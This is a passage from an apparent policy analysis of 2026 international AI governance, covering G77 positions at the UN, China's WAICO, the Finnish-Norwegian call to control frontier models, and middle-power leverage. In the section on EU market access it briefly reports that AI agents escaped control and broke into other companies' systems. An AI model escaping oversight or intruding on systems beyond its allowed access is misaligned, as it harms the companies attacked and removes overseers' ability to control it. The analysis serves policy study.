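| Capacity-building | Only the words "capacity gaps" | A clause on access, computing and skills, and a paragraph on help from UN agencies | As in July |
| A role in nominations | "Due consideration" for nominations by states and others | No mention of nominations by states | "Due consideration" for nominations by states |
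| A clear outcome | A chapter on AI in a later review of the Compact | A negotiated declaration | Consultations to agree on "common understandings" |
| Continuity | A review of both bodies | The Assembly may decide whether they continue | As in July |

The drafts do not show which states proposed each change, so the Group may not be responsible for all of them. The Group did best on capacity-building, but the new wording does not commit anyone to fund it. The UN secretariat has to support both bodies from existing resources, and the resolution only encourages donors to contribute.

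The Group came close to getting a stronger outcome from the Dialogue. The United Nations draft of July called for a declaration that companies and other organisations could also endorse, but six weeks later consultations among governments had replaced it. The Group said it wanted a clear outcome, so it probably did not ask for the change. The European Union told the Assembly that its priorities had been the panel's scientific independence and a Dialogue open to participants other than states, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. Neither aim required a weaker declaration. The United States, which later rejected both bodies, is a more likely source of the change, but there is no direct evidence for this.

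A drawback of giving states a role in nominations is that governments can put forward people close to them. When the Assembly appointed the panel, Ukraine abstained because it objected to an expert nominated by Russia who, it said, had close links to Russian state institutions.

### Much about access, little about frontier risk

Since August 2025 the Group of 77 has added to its requests at almost every stage. In January 2026 it asked for financing and technology transfer, "in particular from developed to developing countries" (Group of 77, 2026). In April it asked the Dialogue's co-chairs, El Salvador and Estonia, to include a proposed Global Fund on AI, the water and energy used by data centres, AI's effects on jobs, the accountability of technology companies, and "unilateral coercive measures", a UN term for sanctions that states impose without a UN mandate. It also made practical requests,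 such as travel support and no overlapping sessions, because many of its delegations are small.

The longest list of demands came from the Group of 77 in May. The group called for affordable and non-discriminatory access to data, computing power and foundation models (large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many uses). It wanted states to examine carefully any measure that restricts flows of technology. It also insisted that AI rules respect national sovereignty and leave developing countries free to choose their own policies.

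The Group of 77 has said almost nothing about frontier risk. In seven statements between August 2025 and July 2026, it never mentioned loss of human control, tests for dangerous capabilities, or limits on training. Its strongest sentence on safety came in May 2026, when it said that voluntary approaches alone were "insufficient to address systemic risks". This could support binding rules on frontier labs, but the surrounding passage is about bias, surveillance and discrimination, and the Group did not propose any particular rule. At the Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026, it described AI as "first and foremost, a development issue". In one paragraph of that speech, it endorsed safe AI, transparency and human oversight, and said that countries would need concrete support to put these principles into practice.

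This emphasis partly reflects the topics of the meetings. The May session dealt with AI's effects on society and the gap between rich and poor countries, so access was a natural subject. The Group has not opposed frontier rules, but has left them to others to discuss.

The South Centre, an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, went a little further in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), asking for a substantive part in setting "safety approaches and evaluation frameworks" and for help building institutions that can test AI systems.

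### What the bloc's support was worth

In February 2026 the Secretary-General proposed forty experts for the panel, and the United States asked for a recorded vote. Its representative called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records that the Assembly appointed the forty by 117 votes to 2. Paraguay joined the United States in voting no, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Uruguay, which had taken over as chair of the Group, backed the list and regretted the call for a vote.

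Only about sixty UN members are outside the Group, so even if all of them except the United States and Ukraine voted yes, about half of the 117 yes votes must have come from the Group. However, the motion would have passed without the Group's votes. The European Union spoke for its 27 members and for 14 other states that did not abstain, and none of these 41 belongs to the Group. American allies in Europe and Asia voted yes, according to The Pioneer's *UN panel on impact of artificial intelligence*. If all 41 did so, they outnumbered the two opponents, the Group supplied at most 76 yes votes, and more than fifty of its members did not vote.

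The motion would have passed if the Group had abstained, but its more than 130 members could have voted the list down. The Group's support also made it hard for Washington to present the panel as the project of a few rival governments. The Group had agreed to the resolution in 2025 without getting everything it wanted. If it had held out for the negotiated declaration, it might have ended up with neither body.

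The panel has since taken the discussion beyond development. Its preliminary report, presented in Geneva, found that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle was doubling every four to seven months while reliable methods of control lagged behind. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes the report and a discussion in which some policy specialists thought the report had widened the UN's attention from capacity-building to safety and security. By supporting a panel with a broad mandate, the Group helped to produce evidence about risks it rarely raises itself. But the panel's co-chairs decided not to recommend policies, so governments will have to make any rules that follow from the evidence.

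### Does the bloc crowd out frontier safety?

Before the Geneva meeting, the organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions. According to Tanner and colleagues, governments were the only group that put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Most governments belong to the G77, so the bloc's priorities probably explain much of this result.

Safety was one of four themes in Geneva, alongside AI's opportunities, the AI divide and human rights. The Group accepted all four and asked for additions. But the meeting lasts only two days a year, so every addition leaves less time for the other subjects. In their summary, the co-chairs saw signs of agreement in four areas: AI's promise for development, the gap in capacity, human rights (particularly the protection of children), and the need for cooperation. Frontier risk was not one of them, according to the UN Innovation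 Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that 163 countries were represented, and the co-chairs could hardly claim agreement among them on a subject that the largest bloc barely mentions.

There is less evidence for the charge that the Group prefers weak texts. In 2025 it asked for a clearer outcome than it got, and at the launch of the Dialogue that September it wanted "practical, actionable and implementable outcomes" (Group of 77, 2025). It has consistently sought concrete outcomes, at least when they would bring its members money and technology. It is more cautious about duties for governments. In May it said that AI frameworks should support development and not constrain it. A government could cite that principle against a limit on training or inspections of its data centres.

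#### China's influence

Some of the Group's language suits China. In May the Group complained that a few countries and corporations, "mainly from the North", controlled AI. This is true of computing power, since the UN panel found that the United States has about 75 per cent of the capacity of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent. But the complaint leaves out China, which ranks second. The Group also asks developed countries for technology, which demands little of China because it counts itself as developing. The Group's objection to barriers on technology resembles China's complaint about American controls on chip exports.

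Members' own long-standing demands could also explain all of this. Cuba, Iran and other members have fought sanctions for decades, and the Group was asking for technology transfer long before it discussed AI. It is also hard to blame China for the Group's silence on frontier risk, because China says more about the subject when it speaks alone. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping called for greater awareness of AI's risks and for keeping the technology under human control, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026).

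China's presence would matter more if other members wanted the Group to demand restraint from both the United States and China, because China could block any wording that applied to its own labs. A demand aimed only at American labs would have little influence in Washington. Members that want to press both governments equally therefore have a reason to do so outside the Group.

### How far do the members agree?

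In September 2026, members of the Group addressed the Assembly's annual debate and a Security Council meeting on AI. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects quotations from both. The quotations differ considerably, though they are short and speeches of this kind are partly for audiences at home.

The bloc's members agree that they should be represented when rules on AI are written. Barbados called for rules "that every State has had the opportunity to shape", and South Africa demanded a role for Africa in writing them. Bangladesh asked for technology transfer and affordable access. The foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo told the Security Council that developing countries must not become "mere users" of technologies designed elsewhere, as reported in The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say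 in shaping AI future* (2026).

The Group's members disagree about restraint. Argentina, a founding member, promised not to regulate AI pre-emptively. Nigeria's vice president said that his country would not "surrender our technological future to paranoia". India defended each nation's right to develop its own models in line with its own goals. That position does not rule out safety rules, but it would be hard to reconcile with a limit on who may build frontier systems. Pakistan said it took calls to slow frontier AI seriously, but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". A few members, including Kenya and South Africa, had signed the Finnish-Norwegian call for control of frontier models.

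Several of the other governments in the collection are outside the bloc. Türkiye, which urged countries to move faster towards a UN convention on AI, is not a member, and neither are Japan and South Korea. Paraguay and Tunisia are members, so when they abstained in February, they broke with the position that Uruguay presented on their behalf. Ukraine also abstained, but it is not a member.

This pattern probably explains why the Group says much more about access than about frontier risk. Nearly every member would benefit from more money and technology, so their requests are easy to combine. But because the Group works by consensus, the member least willing to accept restraint has the most influence over its position on restraint, and at present that member is probably Argentina. The Group could get around this by letting members that want frontier rules negotiate together while the others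 stand aside. Paraguay's vote suggests that the Group can tolerate open dissent, at least when the stakes are low.

Members also have ties to rival powers. Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama joined the American supply-chain initiative Pax Silica in June 2026, according to Tanner and colleagues. A month later, other members went to Shanghai to sign an agreement that China had proposed.

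### The World AI Cooperation Organization

On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to create the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), with headquarters in Shanghai. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental body that will promote cooperation and global governance, and steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". The founders include Brazil, Cuba, Indonesia, Pakistan, Russia, Serbia and ten African countries, according to their own governments, the Chinese ministry or TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

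Eight more states signed at the end of July, including Iran, Tanzania and Vietnam, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By 12 August, China's foreign minister put the number of founders at 38. Most of them belong to the G77, but they make up no more than about a quarter of its members. No member of the G7 or the European Union has signed.

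In November, China became the first country to ratify the agreement creating the World AI Cooperation Organization, as reported in Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026). Russia's government accepted the agreement later that month, according to Vesti.ru's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*.

Anna Sytnik's *Интеллектуальное большинство* describes the text of the WAICO agreement, which Russia's foreign ministry published. Any state may join. Each member has one vote in a governing council, which seeks consensus and otherwise decides by a two-thirds majority. If all 38 signatories joined and voted, 26 votes would carry a decision and 13 could block one, so China would have no formal veto. It could still have a lot of influence through money and staff, since the agreement doesn't limit any single donor's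 share of contributions. WAICO covers only civilian uses of AI. It has no permanent scientific body of its own and no compulsory procedure for settling disputes.

Formally, WAICO does not compete with the UN. The agreement follows the purposes of the UN Charter, and the Secretary-General attended the signing. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* adds that WAICO will treat the UN as the central platform. According to Sytnik, WAICO's supporters expect the two organisations to do different work. The UN lets 193 states work out principles but does not provide chips, cloud computing or rights to models. WAICO could train specialists, run joint projects and match countries that need technology with suppliers.

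This is close to what the Group has been asking the UN to provide. If WAICO delivers it, members may put less effort into the Dialogue, whose future after its second session in May 2027 is undecided. WAICO also overlaps with the Dialogue on rules, because it intends to help align technical standards.

It is uncertain whether WAICO will deliver. Xi announced 5,000 training places for developing countries, or about 130 per founding member if only founding members received them. Participants in a discussion reported by Tanner and colleagues thought WAICO offered more optics than commitments, and that China had so far helped other countries more through its open-source models than through diplomacy.

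The sharper rivalry is with Washington. Kazakhstan, which is not in the G77, joined Pax Silica in June and WAICO in July. According to Sytnik, the American government has drafted a warning that states in both groups could lose their place in Pax Silica. She adds that Singapore, a Pax Silica participant, is still considering WAICO's invitation, while Bangladesh has chosen to be an observer.

WAICO's effect on frontier rules depends largely on how China uses it. Its stated aims include safety, but neither the ministry nor Sytnik mentions tests, thresholds or limits on training. If China and the United States agreed on such rules, China could use WAICO to encourage developing countries to adopt them. Without such an agreement, WAICO offers these countries technology and asks for no safety commitments in return.

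### Could access be exchanged for restraint?

In the most hopeful case, the bloc would accept safety rules in return for access to AI. The Group has not offered this. It came closest in Geneva, when it said that safety principles must come with concrete support. Pakistan may also be willing to discuss an exchange, since it would accept slower development if that did not mean exclusion.

The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty contains a similar exchange. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them in return for a right to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament talks. India and Pakistan never joined, and India has long called the treaty discriminatory, which helps explain why talk of pacing AI makes some governments think of gatekeeping. A further difficulty is that many of the states that promised not to acquire nuclear weapons could have built them eventually,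 whereas most G77 members have no frontier development to restrain.

The Group's members could also offer to bar the sale of models that had not passed agreed tests, and to require inspections of large data centres built on their territory. The Democratic Republic of the Congo and South Africa both linked AI to their minerals in September, although withholding these would also cost the exporters income. Members could also accept limits on publishing the weights of the most dangerous models. This might be their most valuable concession, but it would be a large sacrifice, because free models that anyone can adapt are the cheapest way to gain the independence the Group wants.

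What they would get in return matters just as much. Suppose that accepting a safety rule costs the bloc 2 and is worth 3 to the states that host labs. Those states could offer three kinds of access:

| Offer | Worth to the bloc | Cost to the lab states | Bloc's net gain | Lab states' net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use of models that stay on the labs' servers | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Computing centres and training for local developers | 5 | 4 | 3 | −1 |
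| The weights of frontier models | 6 | 7 | 4 | −4 |

Only the first offer, computing and training, leaves both sides better off. Half as much would still benefit both, with a gain of 0.5 for the bloc and 1 for the lab states. Sharing model weights would hurt the lab states most, because nobody can take the weights back and they spread the capabilities that the safety rule is meant to control.

The Group says use alone is not enough, which makes the exchange harder to agree. In Geneva it argued that the next divide would be about the capacity to shape AI, and the co-chairs likewise called for capacity and "not access alone" in their summary. The Group's list also includes technology transfer, the extra demand that ruined the deal in the earlier inspections example.

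Rival offers could make an agreement harder to reach. Suppose China provides technology worth 2 to the bloc and attaches no safety conditions. If members can accept both offers, the American offer of hosted models is still worth an extra 1 to them. But if they must give up the Chinese offer to get the American one, they would lose 1 overall, so they refuse. A rule that forced states to choose between Pax Silica and WAICO would have this effect.

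Developing countries would also need to trust that access will last. A lab or its government can cut off a hosted model within hours, and a country that had accepted inspections in return for access could not take back what inspectors had learned from its data centres. Tanner and colleagues report that many Pax Silica signatories are already seeking assurances about continued access to American frontier models, after Washington held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5. Lab states could reduce the problem by paying for some of the access in advance, or by building computing centres in the countries that accept the rules.

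Help with testing may be the easiest kind to offer first. The South Centre has asked for it, and the Group wants stronger regulatory authorities. It would cost the lab states far less than computing centres on the scale the Group wants, and it need not involve sharing model weights. A regulator that can test models can also keep unsafe ones off its market, so this help would directly support frontier rules.

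## Can middle powers move the United States and China by acting together?

In 2026 the governments that pushed hardest for control of frontier AI were mostly middle powers. Nearly all the leading labs are in the United States and China, so middle powers cannot restrain them directly. They can instead try to persuade or pressure the American and Chinese governments, or write rules among themselves and hope those two join later.

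### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

In September 2026, after several warnings from inside AI companies, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, began contacting colleagues abroad. He said governments would have stepped in if the heads of three arms companies had admitted they were losing control of their products, Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026) reported on 16 September. On 21 September, he and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models at the UN in New York.

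The text, which the President of the Republic of Finland published, contains three demands:

- **Companies** should adopt transparent safety protocols. These should include mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, by experts with enough access to assess the risks.
- **Governments and regional organisations** should coordinate standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They should also make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
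- **UN member states** should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI capabilities cross certain thresholds.

These demands leave governments a lot of discretion. The signatories did not promise to legislate, although only a government can turn a company's promise to test its models into a requirement. They also did not define the thresholds, as the Hindustan Times points out, or propose any limit on training. A government that wanted strict limits and one that only wanted better testing could both sign, which probably helped Støre and Stubb gather signatures so quickly.

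Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). That agency inspects nuclear sites to check that states are not diverting material to weapons. But the United States and the Soviet Union both supported its creation in 1957, so it is not a precedent for an inspectorate that the leading powers oppose.

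#### Who signed, and what happened next

Twenty states and the European Commission signed the call, though newspapers give different numbers. The published list has 22 names, but Stubb and his prime minister both signed for Finland, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the Commission. The Finnish government also counts 20 states. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, gave 21 countries plus the Commission, probably because she counted Finland twice. The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026) has 21 in its headline and 22, the number of names, in its web address.

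Eight of the 20 states belong to the European Union: Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Ireland, Latvia, the Netherlands and Spain. Another seven are Australia, Canada, Iceland, Kazakhstan, Moldova, Norway and Türkiye. The other five belong to the G77: Bahrain, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. Japan, India, Britain and France did not sign at the launch.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the Call on the day it launched, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). The UN's scientific panel on AI published a brief on the loss of human control at the same time. Outlook India reported that the panel examined an incident involving AI agents and treated a possible loss of control as a matter of collective security.

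The Call remained open for other leaders to endorse. At least 11 of the 31 countries at the online meeting on 28 October had not signed at the launch. Romania, whose foreign minister took part, was one of them, but taking part did not mean endorsing the text. Støre said afterwards that participants agreed governments could not ignore the warnings about AI. Experts from interested states will now study how to make AI safer and discuss possible international mechanisms, according to Cotidianul. Calea Europeană reported that Romania offered to contribute to thematic groups. This work is preparatory, and the governments have not agreed to negotiate a treaty.

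Norway has continued the effort in smaller groups. It will make frontier AI safety its main priority when it chairs Nordic-Baltic cooperation on digital policy in 2027, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). All eight Nordic-Baltic states except Lithuania and Sweden signed the Call. Finland also joined the Paris call of 9 November (Teige, *Finland’s AI Safety Push*, 2026).

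### Can the shared members bridge the blocs?

The Call demands trusted evaluation in every region, which is similar to the help with testing that the South Centre requested. Kenya or South Africa could present such help to the G77 as a benefit to its members, and could tell the Finnish-Norwegian group how much help would win the G77's support. Kenya has already represented the G77 in talks on AI.

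If every UN member voted, a resolution to create the proposed institution would need 97 votes. The 20 signatory states and the other 19 members of the European Union have 39, so most of the remaining 58 would have to come from the G77.

However, five members cannot change the position of a bloc that decides by consensus. Three of them, Bahrain, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, are also rich, and Singapore belongs to Pax Silica, so poorer members may doubt that these states speak for them. The day after the launch, India's foreign minister, Subrahmanyam Jaishankar, urged developing countries to use their own platforms to keep their concerns from losing priority, according to Outlook India. He did not reject the Call, but he appealed for solidarity within the Global South, and India had not signed.

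The five could achieve more by bringing the G77 one practical proposal, such as a fund for national testing centres, than by asking it to endorse the whole Call. The G77 would not need to change its general view of frontier risk, and members that opposed restraint could still accept the money.

Some middle powers might also act as go-betweens for Washington and Beijing. In RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh suggested in 2025 that states on good terms with both China and the West could help them develop a common understanding of AI risks. His example was Singapore, which had played that role on cybersecurity, although he thought the role would be harder to play now. Kazakhstan may have the widest connections of any signatory, since it belongs to both Pax Silica and WAICO. If Washington made states choose between the two, Kazakhstan would lose much of its value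 as a go-between.

### What would a middle-power agreement contain?

Some proposals for cooperation among middle powers aim to restrain the leading labs, while others aim to reduce dependence on them. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, told the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that middle powers had to act together or have their fate decided by others. On AI, he wanted like-minded democracies to cooperate so that they would not have to choose between dominant states and giant technology companies. In March, Canada and Norway agreed to explore sharing computing capacity and working together on frontier models designed for safety, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada-Norway Joint Statement on Sovereign Technology and AI Cooperation* (2026). The Norwegian Government reported that they also discussed Norway joining a Sovereign Technology Alliance.

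In late 2025, Andrea Miotti and three colleagues proposed a much more confrontational plan. Without waiting for either superpower, middle powers would make a binding agreement to prevent the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They would restrict trade in AI inputs with states that stayed outside, and the pressure on the superpowers would increase as more states joined. This is the kind of club described earlier, and it has the same difficulty at the start because a small membership can impose only a small penalty.

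Britain's plan is closer to conventional diplomacy. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the G20 to agree on an AI compact in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists the compact's four principles: humans should be able to detect problems and intervene, developers should disclose risks and incidents, independent experts should assess how companies manage risks, and the public should benefit. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, is expected to propose technical standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December 2026.

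The G20 includes the United States and China and decides by consensus, so either could block the compact or weaken it. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), which summarises a Politico analysis, describes American reservations, Chinese ambitions and pressure from technology companies as obstacles to the British plan. The British government has also spoken of a "coalition of the willing", according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). Such a coalition might let Britain go ahead with fewer states if the G20 refused, but those states would have the same problem as the Finnish-Norwegian group.

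The timetable is also slow. Burnham himself said the world could not wait until the November 2027 summit to act, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. He cited a letter in which AISI said there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

Britain and Norway have agreed to look for ways their initiatives could reinforce each other, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* of 12 November. The statement creates no legal obligations. If the two efforts remain separate, their sponsors will be asking many of the same governments to spend time on similar texts. If they merge, the Finnish-Norwegian group could bring support from outside the G20, and Britain a meeting where both the United States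 and China have a seat.

### What could middle powers withhold or offer?

#### Chipmaking tools and components

The Netherlands has the strongest single source of leverage, ASML's monopoly on the most advanced chipmaking machines. German companies make the mirrors and lasers for those machines, Japan supplies many of the other tools and chemicals that chip factories use, and South Korea makes most of the fast memory that AI chips need. The Netherlands and Germany signed the Call at its launch, but Japan and South Korea did not.

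A ban on new machines would work slowly, because factories could keep using the ones they had. Refusing to maintain installed machines would work faster, but it would also interrupt the supply of chips for phones, cars and hospitals, including in Europe.

The cost of stopping exports would fall mainly on one or two countries, while the benefits would be shared. Suppose that stopping exports would cost the Netherlands 8 and have a 50 per cent chance of producing an agreement worth 2 to each of 20 states, including the Netherlands. The Netherlands could expect to gain 1 and lose 8, so it would not act alone. The other 19 states could expect to gain 19 between them, so they could pay the Netherlands 7 to cover its net loss and still expect to be 12 better off. No fund exists to make such payments, and without one a threat to stop exports is hard to believe.

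Both great powers could retaliate. ASML makes essential light sources in California, and Washington can restrict exports of products that contain American technology. China showed its leverage in 2025, after the Dutch government took powers over Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands. Beijing stopped exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, European carmakers warned of shortages, and the Dutch government suspended its order after about seven weeks.

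So far governments have mostly used this leverage alongside Washington, to deny China advanced machines. Even that causes disputes. The National reports opposition in the Netherlands to a new measure to curb China's access to chips.

Using the supply of tools as leverage only against China could also make the United States less willing to accept an agreement, because a leader that becomes more confident of winning a race has less reason to join a treaty, as in Aarne and Petrie's model. To move both governments, middle powers would have to make the supply of tools depend on how both behave, and no American ally has shown any sign of doing that.

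#### Market access and the European Union

Access to the European Union's market of about 450 million people is easier to use as leverage, because the Union already sets conditions on it. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models sold there to assess and reduce systemic risks and to report serious incidents. The Commission can fine them up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. Member states pass such laws by qualified majority, but sanctions and common foreign-policy positions normally need unanimity, so the Union is better at setting conditions for its own market than at bargaining with Washington as a bloc.

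EU members have also taken different positions on the Call. At the launch, von der Leyen signed for the Commission, but the leaders of 19 of the 27 member states had not.

European leaders discussed AI strategy together for the first time in Dublin on 13 November 2026. António Costa, the president of the European Council, said experience with the AI Act would let the Union help shape international standards, according to InfoCom's *Η ΕΕ βάζει στο τραπέζι τη χρηματοδότηση ευρωπαϊκών μοντέλων AI* (2026). He named the G7, the G20 and the UN as places to do it. But much of the meeting was about financing European models and reducing dependence on foreign suppliers. The leaders will return to the subject on 5 February 2027.

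Because of this dependence, using market access as leverage could also hurt Europe. If a lab delayed or withdrew its products, European firms would fall behind competitors elsewhere. iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* reported that the G7 discussed a "trusted partners" scheme in June that would give other countries access to advanced American models. Washington could require those partners to accept American terms. It could also impose tariffs, which President Trump threatened in 2025 against countries whose digital rules hurt American companies. Chinese labs earn less from European customers than American labs do, and anyone can download their open-weight models, so excluding them would be difficult and would do China little harm.

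Another weakness is that market rules mainly cover products on sale. A company could train a dangerous model abroad and use it internally without ever offering it to Europeans. European governments have begun to prepare for accidents with such models, after AI agents escaped control and broke into other companies' systems during the summer. Hungary has proposed a team of evaluators with security clearance and national contact points for cases in which a developer loses control of a model, according to Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave*.

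Before the Dublin meeting, Finland and Estonia asked for an independent European capacity to evaluate the most advanced models, and for investment in European frontier models as a basis for influence. These two requests could have opposite effects on safety. In the race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, an additional competitor can increase the danger. A European lab might give the European Union a place in negotiations but make it harder for all the participants to slow down. Better evaluation would increase Europe's influence without adding a competitor.

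#### Sites, talent, votes and a ready text

Several signatories have room and energy for large data centres. Norway and Iceland have plenty of renewable electricity, and the United Arab Emirates has energy and capital. These countries could require inspections of the largest training runs on their territory. Developers might respond by building elsewhere, so hosts would lose investment unless they adopted the same rules together. The United States could also refuse licences for the American chips that most of these centres need. Since most of the world's AI supercomputer capacity is in the United States, hosts elsewhere could affect only part of the leading labs' work, and they have even less influence over centres in China.

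Talent is difficult to use as a threat. Britain and Canada have trained many leading researchers, but a democratic government can't easily stop them from taking jobs in California, and American companies can outbid most public employers. A government can still hire some of them to evaluate models. Burnham has offered AISI's expertise to help test companies' models independently, and the Cabinet Office statement provides for AISI to share its testing methods with its Norwegian counterpart. Evaluation work costs money but threatens nobody, and both great powers might find the expertise useful. But evaluators need access to the models, which companies or their governments can refuse unless a law requires it.

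With enough votes, middle powers and developing countries could create a UN institution despite American opposition, as they did with the scientific panel. Voting is easy, although it might damage a government's relations with Washington. But the institution would still need permission to enter American and Chinese data centres, and either country could decline to take part.

Middle powers can also draft an agreement for the United States and China to join later. Drafting takes few resources and could save months if a serious accident changed the American or Chinese government's position. The best evidence that a smaller power can bring the two together is the first AI safety summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in 2023. Dawn's *UK, US, China sign safety pledge at AI summit* reported that the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the summit's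 declaration. The declaration expressed a shared concern about risk but imposed no binding duties.

A similar attempt failed at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. According to press reports that Ó hÉigeartaigh cites, the United States insisted that the statement leave out existential risk, environmental effects and the UN. The resulting text was vague and barely mentioned the aims of the Bletchley summit, yet the United States still refused to sign. Britain, which had begun the series of summits, also refused, because it found the text unclear on global governance and too weak on national security.

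### What happened when states went ahead without the great powers?

Two arms treaties show what states without a decisive capability can achieve by agreeing on rules that the great powers reject. These states hoped to change a norm (a shared expectation about acceptable conduct), even if they could not bind the states that mattered most.

#### The Mine Ban Treaty

In 1996, talks on landmines that required consensus produced only modest restrictions. Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, then invited governments to negotiate a complete ban on anti-personnel mines outside that forum and sign it in Ottawa within about a year. Norway hosted the final negotiations in September 1997, under rules that allowed a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for the Korean peninsula, but the other delegations refused, and it did not sign. In December, 122 states signed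 the treaty, but China, India and Russia also stayed out.

The treaty still affected some outsiders. The United States used almost no anti-personnel mines in the following decades, and China stopped exporting them and destroyed much of its stock. Campaigners also persuaded several American manufacturers, including Motorola, to stop supplying components for mines, even though their government had not joined. This is encouraging for AI, where private companies build the systems. But the treaty was probably not the only cause, because many armed forces had begun to doubt that mines were worth the harm to civilians.

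The norm weakened when security worsened. Russia, which never joined, used mines on a large scale after it invaded Ukraine in 2022, and the United States began sending anti-personnel mines to Ukraine in 2024. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice that they would leave the treaty, citing the Russian threat. Their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026.

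Finland, Estonia and Latvia later signed the Call at its launch. Their governments concluded that it was too dangerous to observe a ban that a hostile neighbour ignored. A middle-power limit on frontier AI could fail for the same reason if members believed that a rival outside the agreement was about to gain a decisive advantage. The threat would feel especially urgent to states that had given up developing their own systems.

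#### The ban on nuclear weapons

In July 2017, 122 states voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. All the nuclear-armed states boycotted the talks. The Netherlands, a member of NATO, cast the only vote against, and Singapore abstained. More than 70 states have since joined, including Ireland, Kazakhstan and South Africa.

Supporters of the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons argue that it makes the weapons less legitimate, and some investors have stopped financing companies that make them. However, no nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty or given up its arsenal because of it, and China's arsenal has grown since 2017. States that rely on American nuclear protection have also stayed out. Similarly, a government might support a strict limit on AI in principle but refuse to sign if it feared losing access to the American models and chips that its companies and armed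 forces used.

#### Changing a norm and binding a state

These cases suggest that a norm is most likely to influence outsiders when complying requires them to give up little. A great power that ignores a widely accepted norm can face criticism, lost contracts and friction with allies. If complying would harm it less than these consequences, it will probably comply without signing anything. If complying would be a much greater burden, as giving up a weapon it considers vital might be, the norm will make little difference. For the United States, landmines were closer to the first case, and nuclear weapons are closer to the second.

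Some rules on frontier AI would burden labs more than others. Testing a model before release and reporting serious incidents are relatively easy for a lab, and its customers, insurers and employees may come to expect both. A lab that slows down while a rival continues could lose the lead. The Call concentrates on testing, reporting and evaluation, so its supporters may get some of what they want even if Washington and Beijing never endorse it. They are much less likely to establish a limit on training without that endorsement.

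A norm also works only if people can see whether outsiders follow it. Minefields injure people for years, and journalists can photograph the victims, but a company can skip a safety test without anyone outside noticing unless an employee speaks up or something goes wrong. Independent evaluation therefore matters even if it has no legal force, because it would give the public something to judge companies by. Even a strong norm does not bind a state, however. Without an obligation or an inspector, governments and labs can drop precautions when competition intensifies, which is when they matter most.

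### A treaty weakened to keep the United States in

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the European Union, took the opposite approach with its convention on AI. Its 46 members negotiated it with the European Union and 11 non-member states, including Argentina, Australia, Canada, Israel, Japan, Mexico and the United States. China did not take part. The organisation adopted the convention in May 2024 and opened it for signature that September.

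The treaty requires parties to make sure the use of AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must assess risks and provide remedies for people whose rights AI has seriously affected. They must also consider whether to suspend or ban some uses. The treaty contains no compute thresholds or inspections of labs, so it would do little by itself to control frontier development.

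The main dispute was over how the treaty should treat companies. Many European negotiators and campaigners wanted public bodies and private firms to have the same duties, but the United States, with some support from other non-European states, wanted to leave private firms out. Under the compromise, the duties apply to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For all other companies, each government can either apply the treaty's duties or address the risks through "other appropriate measures". Governments also do not have to apply the treaty to activities that protect national security, and it does not cover national defence.

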